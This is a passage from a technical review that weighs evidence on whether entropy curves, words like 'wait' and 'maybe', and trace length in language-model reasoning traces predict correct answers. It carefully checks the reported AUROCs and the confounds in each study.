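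The estimate assumes bell curves with equal spreads, which is only roughly true. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the standard deviation among correct solutions was 52.8, larger than the average of 36.9. Since a count can't be negative, the distribution must have a long tail to the right. The spread among incorrect solutions was nearly three times the spread among correct ones. Allowing for the unequal spreads while keeping the bell curves lowers the estimate for this model to about 0.73.

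A more serious problem is that these counts are not adjusted for the length of the trace. Suppose every trace has five spikes per 100 tokens. A correct solution of 1,000 tokens would then have 50 spikes, and an incorrect one of 1,660 tokens would have 83. That is the same ratio of 1.66 found for the mathematics model, with no difference in stability. Comparing spikes per token, or traces of similar length, would show whether length explains all of the gap or only some of it.

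EDIS, the score that Zhu and colleagues build from this observation, has the same weakness:

$$\text{EDIS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(S_{\text{burst}} + S_{\text{rebound}})(1 + \text{Var}(H))$$

$S_{\text{burst}}$ is the number of positions where entropy rises by more than a set amount over a short window. $S_{\text{rebound}}$ is the number where entropy exceeds its lowest earlier value by more than a set amount. Most text contains a nearly certain token early on, and from then on the lowest earlier value is close to zero. After that point, $S_{\text{rebound}}$ counts the tokens with entropy above the threshold, and longer traces tend to have more of them. Despite the name "rebound", a high count therefore does not necessarily mean that the model was confident and then became confused.

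On 26,356 answers from the mathematics model, EDIS had an AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.673 for average entropy. The answers came from four tests, ranging from school arithmetic to the AIME, and from three sampling temperatures (higher temperatures make the choice of tokens more random). AUROC is computed from pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, so many of the pairs here compare an easy question with a hard one, or a low temperature with a high one. Raising the temperature from the lowest setting to the highest cut the model's average accuracy on the arithmetic test from 44% to 22%.

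Better evidence for EDIS comes from choosing among answers to the same question. Zhu and colleagues took a vote among 16 answers, giving more weight to those with low EDIS scores. Accuracy was 60.6%, compared with 46.2% for an ordinary majority vote and 51.7% for a vote weighted by Self-Certainty, although the ordinary vote did slightly better on one of the four tests. Keeping the eight most stable of 128 answers raised average accuracy from 29.9% to 54.5% for the 1.5B model, but only from 58.8% to 62.2% for the stronger Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

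Some of what EDIS detects in weak models is also visible in the text. In one incorrect solution that Zhu and colleagues show, the high-entropy passages contain stray word fragments and Thai characters, which would make a reader distrust the solution even without measuring entropy.

### Rises and drops

*ERR+* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that correct traces have more frequent and larger drops in token entropy, which seems to conflict with the EDIS results. Over a long trace, however, total rises and total drops must be nearly equal, because they differ only by the gap between the entropy of the first token and that of the last. The paper's measurements on school arithmetic problems show a ratio of about 1.0 between the two totals. If correct traces have more total drop, they also have more total rise, and a count of jumps in both directions would probably be higher for them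 too.

The conflict may come partly from differences in model and length. It may also come from the curves that Jiang and colleagues show for the 2024 AIME, which are running averages that fall further in correct traces than in incorrect ones. A running average can fall gradually without any large drop between neighboring tokens. Read that way, the curves support the more modest claim that uncertainty tends to fall over the course of a correct trace, which is compatible with incorrect traces having more spikes.

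Jiang and colleagues do deal with length explicitly. They add up the drops, ignoring very small ones, and divide by the logarithm of the trace's length:

$$\text{ERR} = \frac{\sum_{t=2}^{T}\max(H_{t-1} - H_t - \epsilon,\ 0)}{\log(T+1)}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the trace and $\epsilon$ is the size of drop to ignore. They point out that without the division, a model could raise its score just by writing more. The logarithm only partly prevents this. If a trace grows from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and its drops double, the divisor rises by just 8%, so the score still goes up by about 85%. The weak correction was deliberate, because dividing by length itself penalized long solutions to hard problems. In training, average accuracy was 48.6% with that version and 68.4% with the logarithm.

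The score works as a training signal. A 1.5B model distilled from R1 averaged 66.1% accuracy on five tests across four training runs, compared with 64.2% for ordinary GRPO in the main results, and its answers were shorter. The method also includes a second phase that rewards brevity, so the gains can't all be credited to the entropy score. Training gives the entropy bonus only when the final answer is correct, and Jiang and colleagues warn that a drop in entropy doesn't by itself validate a step. ERR+ therefore helps identify which correct traces to encourage, but it doesn't show whether an answer is correct.

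### The shape of the curve

Grünefeld and colleagues measure uncertainty in three ways: the entropy of the next token, how close the chosen token's probability is to 0.5, and an estimate of how much the prediction depends on the model's exact parameters. They apply each measure to both the next token and the eventual answer, which gives six curves per trace. For each curve, they calculate the average over the early, middle and late parts, the slope of a fitted straight line, and how well that line fits. They then train a simple classifier on these 30 numbers to predict whether the answer is correct.

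Across five small models, the classifier's AUROC on school arithmetic ranged from 0.73 to 0.807, with the highest score for Qwen2.5-0.5B. On short logical deductions, it ranged from 0.80 for Llama 3.1 down to 0.52, hardly better than guessing, for the same Qwen model. This drop was not a failure to transfer from arithmetic to logic, because the classifier was trained separately for each model and test. Qwen's curves contained almost no usable signal on the logic problems.

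Each question had only one trace, so these figures don't compare traces of the same question. A classifier that only recognized hard questions could therefore score well, even early in the trace. The AUROC reached 0.801 with only the first 300 tokens, which could equally reflect recognition of hard questions or, as Grünefeld and colleagues conclude, early detection of errors.

Whether a steady change in uncertainty suggests a correct trace depends on the type of model. In Llama 3.1, which had no special training for reasoning, uncertainty followed a straight line more closely in correct traces than in incorrect ones, but in the reasoning models the reverse was true. Someone who learned from Llama to treat a steady decline in uncertainty as a good sign would therefore be using the wrong rule for a reasoning model.

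Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, uses a simpler rule and a different kind of entropy. After each step of a trace, Zhao has the model finish the solution five times and computes the entropy of the five final answers. If all five agree, the entropy is zero. The trace passes if this entropy never rises by more than 0.01 from one step to the next. The test takes about 25 short extra completions per question, so a reader can't apply it from the trace alone. Zhao tested the rule on 300 school arithmetic problems with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the following results.

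| Entropy of the answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never rose | 152 | 69 | 68.8% |
| Rose at least once | 37 | 42 | 46.8% |

The 22-point gap in accuracy between answers that passed and answers that failed is clear, but the rule separates right answers from wrong ones poorly. Of the 189 right answers, 80% passed, but so did 62% of the 111 wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of about 0.59. A person who accepted the answers that passed and rejected the rest would judge 194 of the 300 correctly, or 64.7%, compared with 63% for accepting every answer.

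In larger runs, traces that passed the test again led to right answers more often than those that failed, at 93.2% against 81.7% on the full set of 1,319 arithmetic problems and 63.7% against 30.4% on 500 harder ones. The same calculation gives an AUROC of about 0.63 for the full set and 0.64 for the harder problems. On the harder problems, more than half of the right answers came from traces that failed the test. When Zhao repeated the smaller experiment with three random seeds, the average gap was only 9.1 points.

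Length could also explain this association, because each additional step gives the entropy another chance to rise. Ranking traces by length alone, shortest first, did as well as Zhao's rule on a summary measure of accuracy at different levels of caution. But the association remained after Zhao controlled for length and rough indicators of difficulty, so the rule seems to capture something more.

The total fall in entropy from the first step to the last did not predict whether the answer was correct. The average fall was slightly larger in traces with wrong answers (0.68) than in those with correct answers (0.59). Zhao attributes this to models that converged quickly on a wrong answer. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) tests across sixteen models whether the correct answer becomes more probable as entropy falls.

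### What the whole curve adds

A single spike in uncertainty is almost useless as a sign of error because correct traces contain many of them. Zhu and colleagues counted an average of 37 spikes per correct solution for one model and 49 for another. The whole curve is more informative because it shows how often uncertainty returns and whether it settles. It can help in choosing among several attempts at the same question, provided that someone has first checked whether a given pattern goes with right or wrong answers for that model and that kind of problem.

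The curve is much less useful for deciding whether to trust a single answer. In Zhao's experiment, 69 wrong answers came from traces in which the model's uncertainty about its answer never rose from one step to the next. Such a curve shows that the model has settled on an answer, but that answer can be wrong.

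## Words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "maybe"

A reader who can't see a model's probabilities can still see words that seem to express doubt. Hedging words, such as "maybe" and "probably", express doubt about a claim, as in "maybe it's 1/4". Self-correction markers, such as "wait" and "alternatively", signal a check or a change of approach, as in "Wait, I can't just strike out the sixes". A model can hedge without checking anything, and it can also correct itself without hedging. The evidence for the two groups differs, and researchers draw the line between them in different places. One list of "hedge markers" discussed below includes "wait", and another study's list of hedging words leaves out "maybe".

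### Where "wait" comes from

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) counted the word "wait" in the output of 120 models and training checkpoints and found that it nearly always comes from the training text, not from reinforcement learning. Earlier reports had described an "aha moment" in which DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to re-examine its steps, because "wait" and similar words became several times more frequent during its reinforcement learning.

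In 18 cases studied, developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that didn't use the word "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style math problems, rose by a median of 42.9 points, but 17 of the 18 models still wrote "wait" fewer than 0.05 times per thousand tokens. One of them reached 91.4% accuracy while writing it four times in about 2.4 million tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models that had learned from written reasoning traces picked up the word. A trace without "wait" can therefore come from a model that reasons well.

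OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from every stage of training, almost never wrote "wait" during the first stage of pretraining. After the next stage, whose data included reasoning traces, it wrote the word 4.0 times per thousand tokens. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4, with a peak of 17.0. But when Kou and colleagues applied their own version of reinforcement learning to the same starting model, the rate fell slightly. They also trained a small mathematics model on 512 examples to open its sentences with "Wait". After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word did not appear in three million tokens of output, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

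How often a model writes "wait" also depends on the sampling settings. When Kou and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6, the final OLMo-3 model went from about 12 to 76.5 uses of "wait" per thousand tokens, and 29% of its responses reached the length limit. A reader therefore can't use one model's normal rate of "wait" to judge another model, or even the same model with different settings.

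### What a "wait" can signal

Kou and colleagues also tested whether OLMo-3 writes "wait" in response to mistakes. They gave it the opening steps of a solution, either correct or containing one planted arithmetic error, and checked whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, the word appeared after 47.1% of the openings with an error and 19.9% of the correct ones. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The final model was 2.9 times as likely to write "wait" after an error as after a correct opening, compared with 2.4 times before reinforcement learning.

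That is a real signal, but most steps in a typical trace are sound, so most "wait"s can still follow sound steps. Suppose one step in 20 contains an error and the rates from this test apply. The share of "wait"s that follow an error is then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.737}{0.05 \times 0.737 + 0.95 \times 0.254} \approx 0.13$$

Even a "wait" that does follow an error may begin its repair, in which case the final answer can still be right.

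"Wait" can also come after the model has effectively settled on its answer. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) cut traces off at successive points, as Yu and colleagues did, and recorded the probability of the correct answer. In traces that ended correctly, this probability often jumped instead of rising gradually. A "wait" before the jump tended to reopen the reasoning, as in "Wait, but actually ...", which Hwang and colleagues call "rethink". After the jump, the word tended to introduce a check of an answer the model already had, as in "Wait, but let me double-check ...", which they call "recall".

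A reader can't apply this distinction directly, because finding the jump requires knowing the right answer and running the model many more times. The distinction also depends only on position, so a "wait" before the jump counts as rethinking even if nothing changes after it. Two models built on the same base differed in how often a rethinking "wait" was followed by a large rise in the probability of the right answer. This was about four times as likely in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had trained on about 800,000 examples, as in s1.1-32B, which had trained on about 1,000, even though s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many rethinking "waits".

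Overall, "wait" was more common in incorrect traces. In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the average probability of starting a new paragraph with "Wait" was 15.4% in correct traces and 25.8% in incorrect ones. For "Alternatively", the figures were 3.7% and 9.0%. In another model, QwQ-32B, "Alternatively" had the largest gap, at 7.8% and 17.8%. These averages compare all correct traces with all incorrect ones, so hard questions may account for much of the difference. Some associations had no obvious meaning and didn't carry over between models. For example, starting a paragraph with "The" was associated with correct answers in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B but with incorrect ones in QwQ-32B.

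These words seem to help some models. When Hwang and colleagues prevented models from writing the words associated with wrong answers, average accuracy over three tests fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and from 74.7% to 70.1% for QwQ-32B. A model seems to write "wait" more often when it is having difficulty, and to benefit from doing so, which would explain why a helpful word is associated with wrong answers. For s1.1-32B, accuracy rose by one point without the words, which fits with its less effective use of them.

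### Correction and doubt on the same question

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared traces for the same question as part of a larger study of 15,282 traces from 15 small open models on six tests. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, read each trace and marked whether it showed each of nine behaviors. These included self-correction, which means revising an earlier claim, and uncertainty acknowledgment, which means expressing doubt or confusion. For each behavior $b$, the researchers calculated its "Behavioral Lift":

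$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b\ \text{present}) - P(\text{correct} \mid b\ \text{absent})$$

Among the text-only models, traces with self-correction led to correct answers 71.3% of the time, compared with 58.9% for traces without it, a Lift of +12.4 points. Traces that expressed uncertainty led to correct answers 51.4% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the others, a Lift of −13.9 points. Even so, a reader who rejected every answer whose trace expressed uncertainty would have rejected slightly more correct answers than incorrect ones.

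For the within-question comparison, Nyandwi and colleagues sampled eight traces for each of 250 MATH-500 problems from two versions of Qwen3-4B, one that writes long reasoning traces ("thinking") and one that does not ("instruct"). For each problem, they subtracted the accuracy of the traces without a behavior from the accuracy of the traces with it, then averaged the differences across problems. For example, if four of the five traces with self-correction were right and one of the three without it was right, the difference for that problem would be 0.80 − 0.33 = +0.47.

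| Behavior | Thinking version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | +0.31 | +0.52 |
| Self-correction | +0.27 | +0.08 |
| Hypothesis testing | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| Uncertainty acknowledgment | +0.01 | −0.09 |

In the thinking version, traces containing a self-correction were much more likely to be right than other traces for the same problem, while expressed doubt made no difference. The finding about doubt suggests that much of the overall link between doubt and error arises because hard questions lead to both. If so, doubt can still help a reader who doesn't know how hard a question is, but it won't help them choose between two attempts at the same question.

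The result for self-correction seems to conflict with the higher rate of "wait" in wrong traces. One reason may be that Hwang and colleagues did not hold the question fixed. Another may be that GPT-4o looked for an actual revision, and a trace can contain "wait" without one. Among traces in which GPT-4o had found a failure of reasoning, those with self-correction had a 39-point higher chance of a correct answer, so self-correction may help largely by repairing mistakes.

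The +0.27 comes from one small model and is an average over the 132 problems that had traces both with and without self-correction. The association may be weaker in stronger models. On a mathematics test with images, the Lift of self-correction fell from +30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to +5.9 at 32 billion, although those figures don't compare traces for the same question.

### A judge that knew the answer

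Confidence calibration is one of the strongest signals in the study and the hardest to interpret. GPT-4o was supposed to mark it as present when a model's expressed certainty matched the strength of its reasoning. Text-only traces with this label were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 20.0% for those without it, a Lift of +79.6 points. But GPT-4o also received the correct answer with each trace, so whether it labeled the confidence as justified could have depended on whether the trace's answer was right.

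The known answer seems to have influenced GPT-4o's labels. The study counts a model as well calibrated if it is unsure when its reasoning is weak, so a hesitant trace with a wrong answer should often qualify. GPT-4o found expressed uncertainty in 30.8% of the wrong traces from text-only models (about 970), but it labeled only 0.6% of the wrong traces (about 20) as calibrated, compared with 84.7% of the correct ones. The other possible explanation is that almost none of those 970 traces expressed doubt that suited the reasoning around it.

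Nyandwi and colleagues offer two replies to the suspicion that calibration is only a stand-in for correctness. The first concerns lucky guesses, in which flawed reasoning leads to a right answer. GPT-4o labeled only 3.4% of these as calibrated, compared with 95.9% of traces with sound reasoning, so a right answer alone was not enough for the label. But GPT-4o also decided which answers were lucky guesses, and it could see the correct answer when it did so. The reply also does not address traces with wrong answers, since a right answer could still be nearly necessary for the label.

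The second reply is that a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations could predict the calibration label among correct traces alone, with an AUROC of 0.77 for the thinking version and 0.89 for the instruct version. The label must therefore contain some information beyond whether the answer was right. There were too few positive labels among incorrect traces to run the same test.

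Three other AI judges agreed moderately to substantially with GPT-4o about calibration, and a manual check of 120 traces confirmed 95.1% of GPT-4o's decisions on six behaviors. Agreement between judges doesn't remove a bias they share, and neither does the within-question comparison, because it uses labels produced in the same way. Nyandwi and colleagues acknowledge that systematic bias remains possible. Labels from a judge that hasn't seen the answer would be a more direct test, and would match the situation of a reader deciding whether to trust an answer.

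Self-correction and expressed doubt are easier to point to in the text, and identifying them depends less on knowing the answer, but automatic judges can get them wrong too. In a small test by Kou and colleagues, people with PhD-level training labeled 60 sentences from OLMo-3, and their labels implied that real revisions had risen from 1.3% to 15.9% during reinforcement learning. One AI judge's labels for the same sentences implied a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while a second judge's labels were close to the human ones.

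### Words that mark errors

*Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) found stronger evidence for some words of doubt. It studied traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025. The models scored about 70% on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems, and about 9% on the open-ended text portion of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions in many subjects. For each common word, the researchers divided the accuracy of traces containing it by the model's overall accuracy on the same test.

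"Complexity", "guess", "stuck" and "hard" had the lowest average ratios, from 0.59 to 0.72. On Omni-MATH, the effect of "guess" was much larger for R1, with a ratio of 0.42, than for Claude, with 0.80. When the trace contained the word, R1's answers were right about 30% of the time and Claude's about 55%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the confidence intervals for "guess" were wide and nearly reached or included 1, which would mean no effect. No word reliably indicated a correct answer on both tests.

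The 25 most harmful words include some that have nothing to do with doubt, such as "four", "per", "positions" and "combination". These may just reflect the type of problem, since both models did worst at discrete mathematics, where such words are common. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues acknowledge that words of uncertainty could also be more common on harder problems.

They also measured hedging in general, as the share of a trace's sentences that contained a word such as "perhaps", "likely" or "might". Its correlation with accuracy was negative but weak for both models on both tests: −0.24 for R1 and −0.14 for Claude on Omni-MATH, and −0.10 and −0.04 on Humanity's Last Exam. If hedging rates followed bell curves with equal spreads for right and wrong answers, these correlations would correspond to AUROCs between about 0.54 and 0.65. The correlations may be weak partly because the word list includes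 "should", "would" and "rather", so a sentence such as "the remainder should be 3" counts as hedged although it may express no doubt.

The most practical proposal in the paper is a rule that marks an answer as wrong if any of the five most harmful words appears in the trace. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the agreement between two yes-or-no variables:

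$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of right answers that the rule accepts, $TN$ the number of wrong answers it rejects, $FP$ the number of wrong answers it accepts, and $FN$ the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect rule scores 1, guessing scores about 0, and a rule that is always wrong scores −1. On Humanity's Last Exam, the rule accepted 39 right answers and 24 wrong ones, and rejected 31 right answers and 46 wrong ones. The numerator is 39 × 46 − 24 × 31 = 1,050 and the denominator is about 4,875, so the coefficient is about 0.215.

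| Test | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Correct verdicts | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 65.7% | 44.3% | 60.7% | 0.215 |
| Omni-MATH | 61.3% | 30.9% | 65.2% | 0.305 |

Both test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the coefficient is nearly the same as the share of wrong answers rejected minus the share of right answers rejected, as the table shows. But the models were right about 71% of the time on Omni-MATH. At that rate, the rule would classify about 67% of answers correctly, which is worse than accepting everything. About 81% of the answers it accepted would be right, but so would 55% of those it rejected. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the models were right 9% of the time, about 14% of the accepted answers would be right. The rule can help a reader decide which answers to check first, but it isn't reliable enough to show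 which ones are right.

These figures may also be somewhat too high, because Vanhoyweghen and colleagues picked the words from the same traces they tested the rule on and don't describe setting any aside. They report that the rule did much better than the models' own stated confidence, which scored only 0.085 and 0.065. However, they turned each stated confidence into a verdict at random, using the confidence as the probability of "correct", and a suitable cutoff might have done better.

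Some evidence suggests that the signal is not specific to one test. A small neural network that checked only for the 25 most harmful words scored 0.239 on Omni-MATH after training on Humanity's Last Exam, and 0.263 on Humanity's Last Exam after training on Omni-MATH. When trained and tested on the same test, it scored 0.354 on Omni-MATH and 0.229 on Humanity's Last Exam. Adding the length of the trace made its predictions worse. On Omni-MATH, accuracy was about 6 points lower for R1 and 3 points lower for Claude with each extra 1,000 words, but Humanity's Last Exam showed no clear relationship. So although a longer trace has more chances to contain any given word, length can't easily explain why the words carry a signal on Humanity's Last Exam. The emotional tone of a trace was less useful. Accuracy on Omni-MATH was highest when the tone stayed nearly even or became slightly more positive,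 and tone made no difference on Humanity's Last Exam.

### The model's confidence and the reader's

In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) tested whether words of doubt show that a model is unsure of its answer. They used nine models and 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They added "So, the answer is" to the end of each trace and recorded the probability that the model gave to its chosen option. They then used one regression to find which words and short phrases went with high or low confidence, and another to find which went with correct answers.

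In a version of R1 distilled into a Llama model, "wait" was associated with higher confidence but did not help predict correctness. In Nemotron, another reasoning model, "alternatively" was associated with lower confidence and lower accuracy. The same phrase often had a positive weight for one model and a negative or negligible weight for another, and Ozaki and colleagues found no phrase that worked consistently across models. A reader who takes "wait" as a sign of low confidence may therefore have the direction wrong.

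Their claim that the phrases cause the overconfidence is weaker. When they told the models to avoid the five phrases most associated with high confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed in seven of the nine models. But telling the models to use those phrases also narrowed it in five of the nine. Since both instructions often narrowed the gap, something other than the phrases may explain the change. Telling the distilled Llama model to avoid the phrases also cut its accuracy from 62.0% to 25.1%.

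### Rates at equal length

A raw count of "wait"s, like a count of entropy spikes, partly measures a trace's length. To account for this, Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, used regression to estimate how each feature differed between correct and incorrect traces, holding constant the trace's length, the model and the problem. On the H-ARC visual puzzles, incorrect traces contained 0.43 more "hedge markers" per 1,000 characters than correct ones. These markers include "wait", "actually", "hmm" and "let me reconsider", so the result concerns self-correction markers at least as much as hedging.

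At that rate, a wrong trace of 20,000 characters would have about nine more markers than a right one. To use that difference, a reader would need to know how many markers to expect from that model on that puzzle. The pattern also changed with the task. In a set of problems about relations between things, failed traces were more repetitive, with a share of repeated five-word sequences 7.4 percentage points higher than in successful ones. Each model made only five to eight errors on that set, so the finding is tentative.

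Wang's result for H-ARC is the opposite of the within-question result for self-correction on MATH-500. But Wang counted words, while the MATH-500 result relied on GPT-4o to identify revisions. Wang also had only one trace per model for each puzzle, so the H-ARC result compares different models attempting the same puzzle. In the regressions, people's successful attempts at the same H-ARC puzzle lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed traces were longer than their successful ones. Readers who have learned from people to see long, visibly effortful work as a good sign may therefore misjudge a model's trace.

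### Early repairs and late reversals

Counting a cue is least useful when nearly every trace contains it. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) studied 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They had the same model, with its reasoning mode off, score how strongly each line of a trace reconsidered or withdrew something. At a fairly low threshold, 93% to 96% of the correct traces for 2024 contained at least one such reversal, as did almost all of the incorrect ones, so a reader who rejected every trace with a reversal would reject nearly all of the right answers. The first reversal also came earlier in correct traces, typically after about 2,000 words, compared with 3,000 in incorrect ones.

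The position of the reversals was more informative. In the last twentieth of the trace, reversals made up 4% to 5% of the lines in correct traces for 2024 and 21% to 25% in incorrect ones. For 2025, the figures were about 3% and 13% to 15%. Incorrect traces also had more clusters of reversals. If reversals within 500 words of each other are counted as one burst, correct traces for 2024 averaged about 1.8 bursts of two or more reversals, and incorrect traces averaged about 4.7.

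Dividing each trace into twentieths adjusts for differences in length, but the burst counts are not adjusted. Both sets of figures also combine traces from easy and hard problems. Simply discarding every trace over 12,000 words raised the accuracy of the remaining 2024 traces from 73.2% to 80.6%. Bursts did better than fixed length limits mainly when the decision had to be made after only 2,000 to 8,000 words.

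The difference between early and late reversals makes sense if the same words indicate different things at different points. Early in a trace, a "wait" can interrupt a bad approach while there is still time to find a better one. Near the end, a check that confirms the answer is harmless, but a string of reversals suggests that the model has not settled on an answer. To tell these cases apart, a reader has to check what follows the word and whether the model's result changes. A word such as "stuck" usually indicates the same thing wherever it appears, so its presence alone can be informative.

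Even a burst may not show where the answer went wrong. In one example from Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, Qwen3-8B was asked to find the smallest positive whole number $m$ for which $m^4 + 1$ is divisible by $17^2$. It reached an equation with no solution, noted that this contradicted a theorem, and wrote "Wait, wait, maybe my error is in the initial steps." It had made an error, writing −16 instead of −17 on one side of the equation. But its final answer, 134, does satisfy the divisibility condition, so the model evidently got past the difficulty that caused the burst. The answer was wrong because the model missed a smaller solution, 110.

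## The length of the trace

Counts of entropy spikes and of words such as "wait" both tend to rise with the length of a trace, so they may partly measure length. Length is also the easiest cue to obtain, even when a company hides the text. Interpreting it is harder, because evidence supports two opposite intuitions about long traces.

### Careful or lost

A long trace can seem like a sign of careful work. People who check their steps take longer, and on the visual puzzles in Wang's study, people's successful attempts lasted longer than their failed ones. Models also tend to be more accurate when they write out a trace before answering. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) collected traces from five open models on multiple-choice questions, cut each trace at every tenth of its length, and forced the model to answer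 immediately. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the models were 31% to 42% accurate with no trace and 49% to 73% accurate with the full trace.

The benefit came from what the traces contained. On GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a larger test, the models' own traces added 18 to 33 points of accuracy. Replacing them with the same number of random tokens changed accuracy by between −3.9 and +4.2 points, and using a trace written for a different question changed it by between −18.4 and +3.0. The models' own traces with the words shuffled added 0.3 to 10.8 points.

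The other intuition is that a long trace means the model is lost. Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, give an example from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Two dog walkers have 16 and 12 dogs and earn the same amount per dog. The ratio of their pay would be the same if the first took on $4x$ more dogs or if the first took over $x$ of the second's, and the task is to find $x$, which isn't zero. The condition is

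$$\frac{16+4x}{12} = \frac{16+x}{12-x}$$

which has the solutions 0 and 5. The model kept arriving at 0, and tried one new reading of the question after another. In another of its traces, which had a limit of 16,000 tokens, the text broke down into scattered words, mostly "Wait".

Both intuitions can be true because they concern different comparisons. Further reasoning within a trace usually improves the answer, but long traces tend to come from questions that the model finds hard. When Ballon and colleagues sorted complete traces into five groups by length, the shorter ones were more accurate for all five models on both tests. They conclude that traces are long largely because the questions are hard, although they could not control for difficulty.

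Further reasoning can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. On 7% to 11% of the GPQA Diamond questions, a model that had been right with no trace was wrong with the full one. Bad reasoning may also be harder to correct when there is more of it. Ballon and colleagues took partial traces that had led one model to a wrong answer and had another model continue them. The second model reached the right answer in 43% to 68% of cases when it received the first fifth of the trace, and in 26% to 50% when it received the first four fifths. Some of that drop is probably due to question difficulty again, because a question that the first model still gets wrong after most of its reasoning is likely to be hard.

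### How well length ranks answers

The strongest evidence that length is informative comes from Devic and colleagues. They tested six reasoning models on ten sets of questions and ranked the answers by trace length, treating those with shorter traces as more likely to be correct. The sets cover medical exams, trivia, school science and graduate-level questions, and one asks for predictions of people's incomes from census data. All six models derive from the Qwen2.5 family, so they can be compared with similar models that had no reasoning training. The table shows AUROCs from runs in which the models also stated their confidence in words.

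| Model | Reasoning training? | Average | Lowest of ten | Highest of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | No | 0.573 | 0.513 | 0.608 |
| iw-SFT-32B | Yes | 0.756 | 0.584 | 0.845 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | Yes | 0.743 | 0.596 | 0.851 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | Yes | 0.709 | 0.572 | 0.814 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Yes | 0.679 | 0.573 | 0.762 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 0.557 | 0.422 | 0.642 |
| Nemotron-7B | Yes | 0.688 | 0.489 | 0.757 |
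| OpenThinker3-7B | Yes | 0.646 | 0.533 | 0.740 |

In a separate run with random sampling, trace length had an average AUROC of 0.728 for OpenThinker2-32B, ranging from 0.616 on SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions in many subjects) to 0.810 on TriviaQA. The average for the untrained 32B model in the same kind of run was 0.595, so the signal was weak before reasoning training, rather than absent as Devic and colleagues describe it. When they asked the untrained model for its five best guesses, length reached an AUROC of 0.759 on TriviaQA.

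An AUROC of 0.728 means that in about 27% of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct answer has the longer trace. Applying the bell-curve estimate used for entropy spikes to the logarithms of the lengths gives a length cutoff for judging a single trace. This cutoff misjudges about a third of the right answers and a third of the wrong ones, so its verdict would be correct 67% of the time. Accepting every answer would be correct about 71% of the time, because OpenThinker2-32B answered that share of these questions correctly. About 83% of the answers the cutoff accepts would be right, but so would 55% of those it rejects.

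The token limits in these experiments may have strengthened the signal. The models could write at most 4,096 tokens in the runs used for the table and 8,192 in the separate run. A trace that reaches the limit before giving an answer is long and would normally count as wrong, which links length to error regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

Even so, length compares well with asking the model how sure it is. For OpenThinker2-32B, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.691, compared with 0.743 for length. Devic and colleagues also rescaled both scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and added them, which gave 0.760. Across four 32B models, ten sets of questions and three ways of asking for confidence, the sum did best in 110 of 120 cases. Length worked nearly as well when the prompt asked only for an answer, with an average AUROC of 0.735 for OpenThinker2-32B.

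### Forking words

Devic and colleagues explain the signal mainly through "forking" words, which tend to appear where token entropy is high, meaning the text could easily have gone another way. To find these words, they estimated the entropy at each occurrence of a token from the 30 most probable options, averaged the estimates for each token, and kept the 50 tokens with the highest averages on each set of questions. They left out tokens that appeared in fewer than 20 responses, since those might only be answers to particular questions.

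Some of the words express doubt, but many do not. The highest-ranked tokens for Skywork-OR1-32B across all ten sets include "Could" and "Sometimes", but also "Yeah" and "Plus". "Wait" ranks 33rd and "maybe" 43rd. According to Devic and colleagues, an uncertain model reaches more of these forks, which makes its trace longer and its answer less likely to be right.

The results fit this account. In the two reasoning models that Devic and colleagues examined, the count of forking words rose closely with length, with a median rank correlation well above 0.8 (1 would mean that the two put traces in the same order). The correlation was weaker in the untrained model. For OpenThinker2-32B, the count had an average AUROC of 0.738, slightly above the 0.728 for length. Counting only the best single word on each set gave 0.724, and that word was "maybe" on seven of the ten sets. However, the researchers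 chose the best word by looking at which answers were right, so a reader who had to choose in advance would probably do worse.

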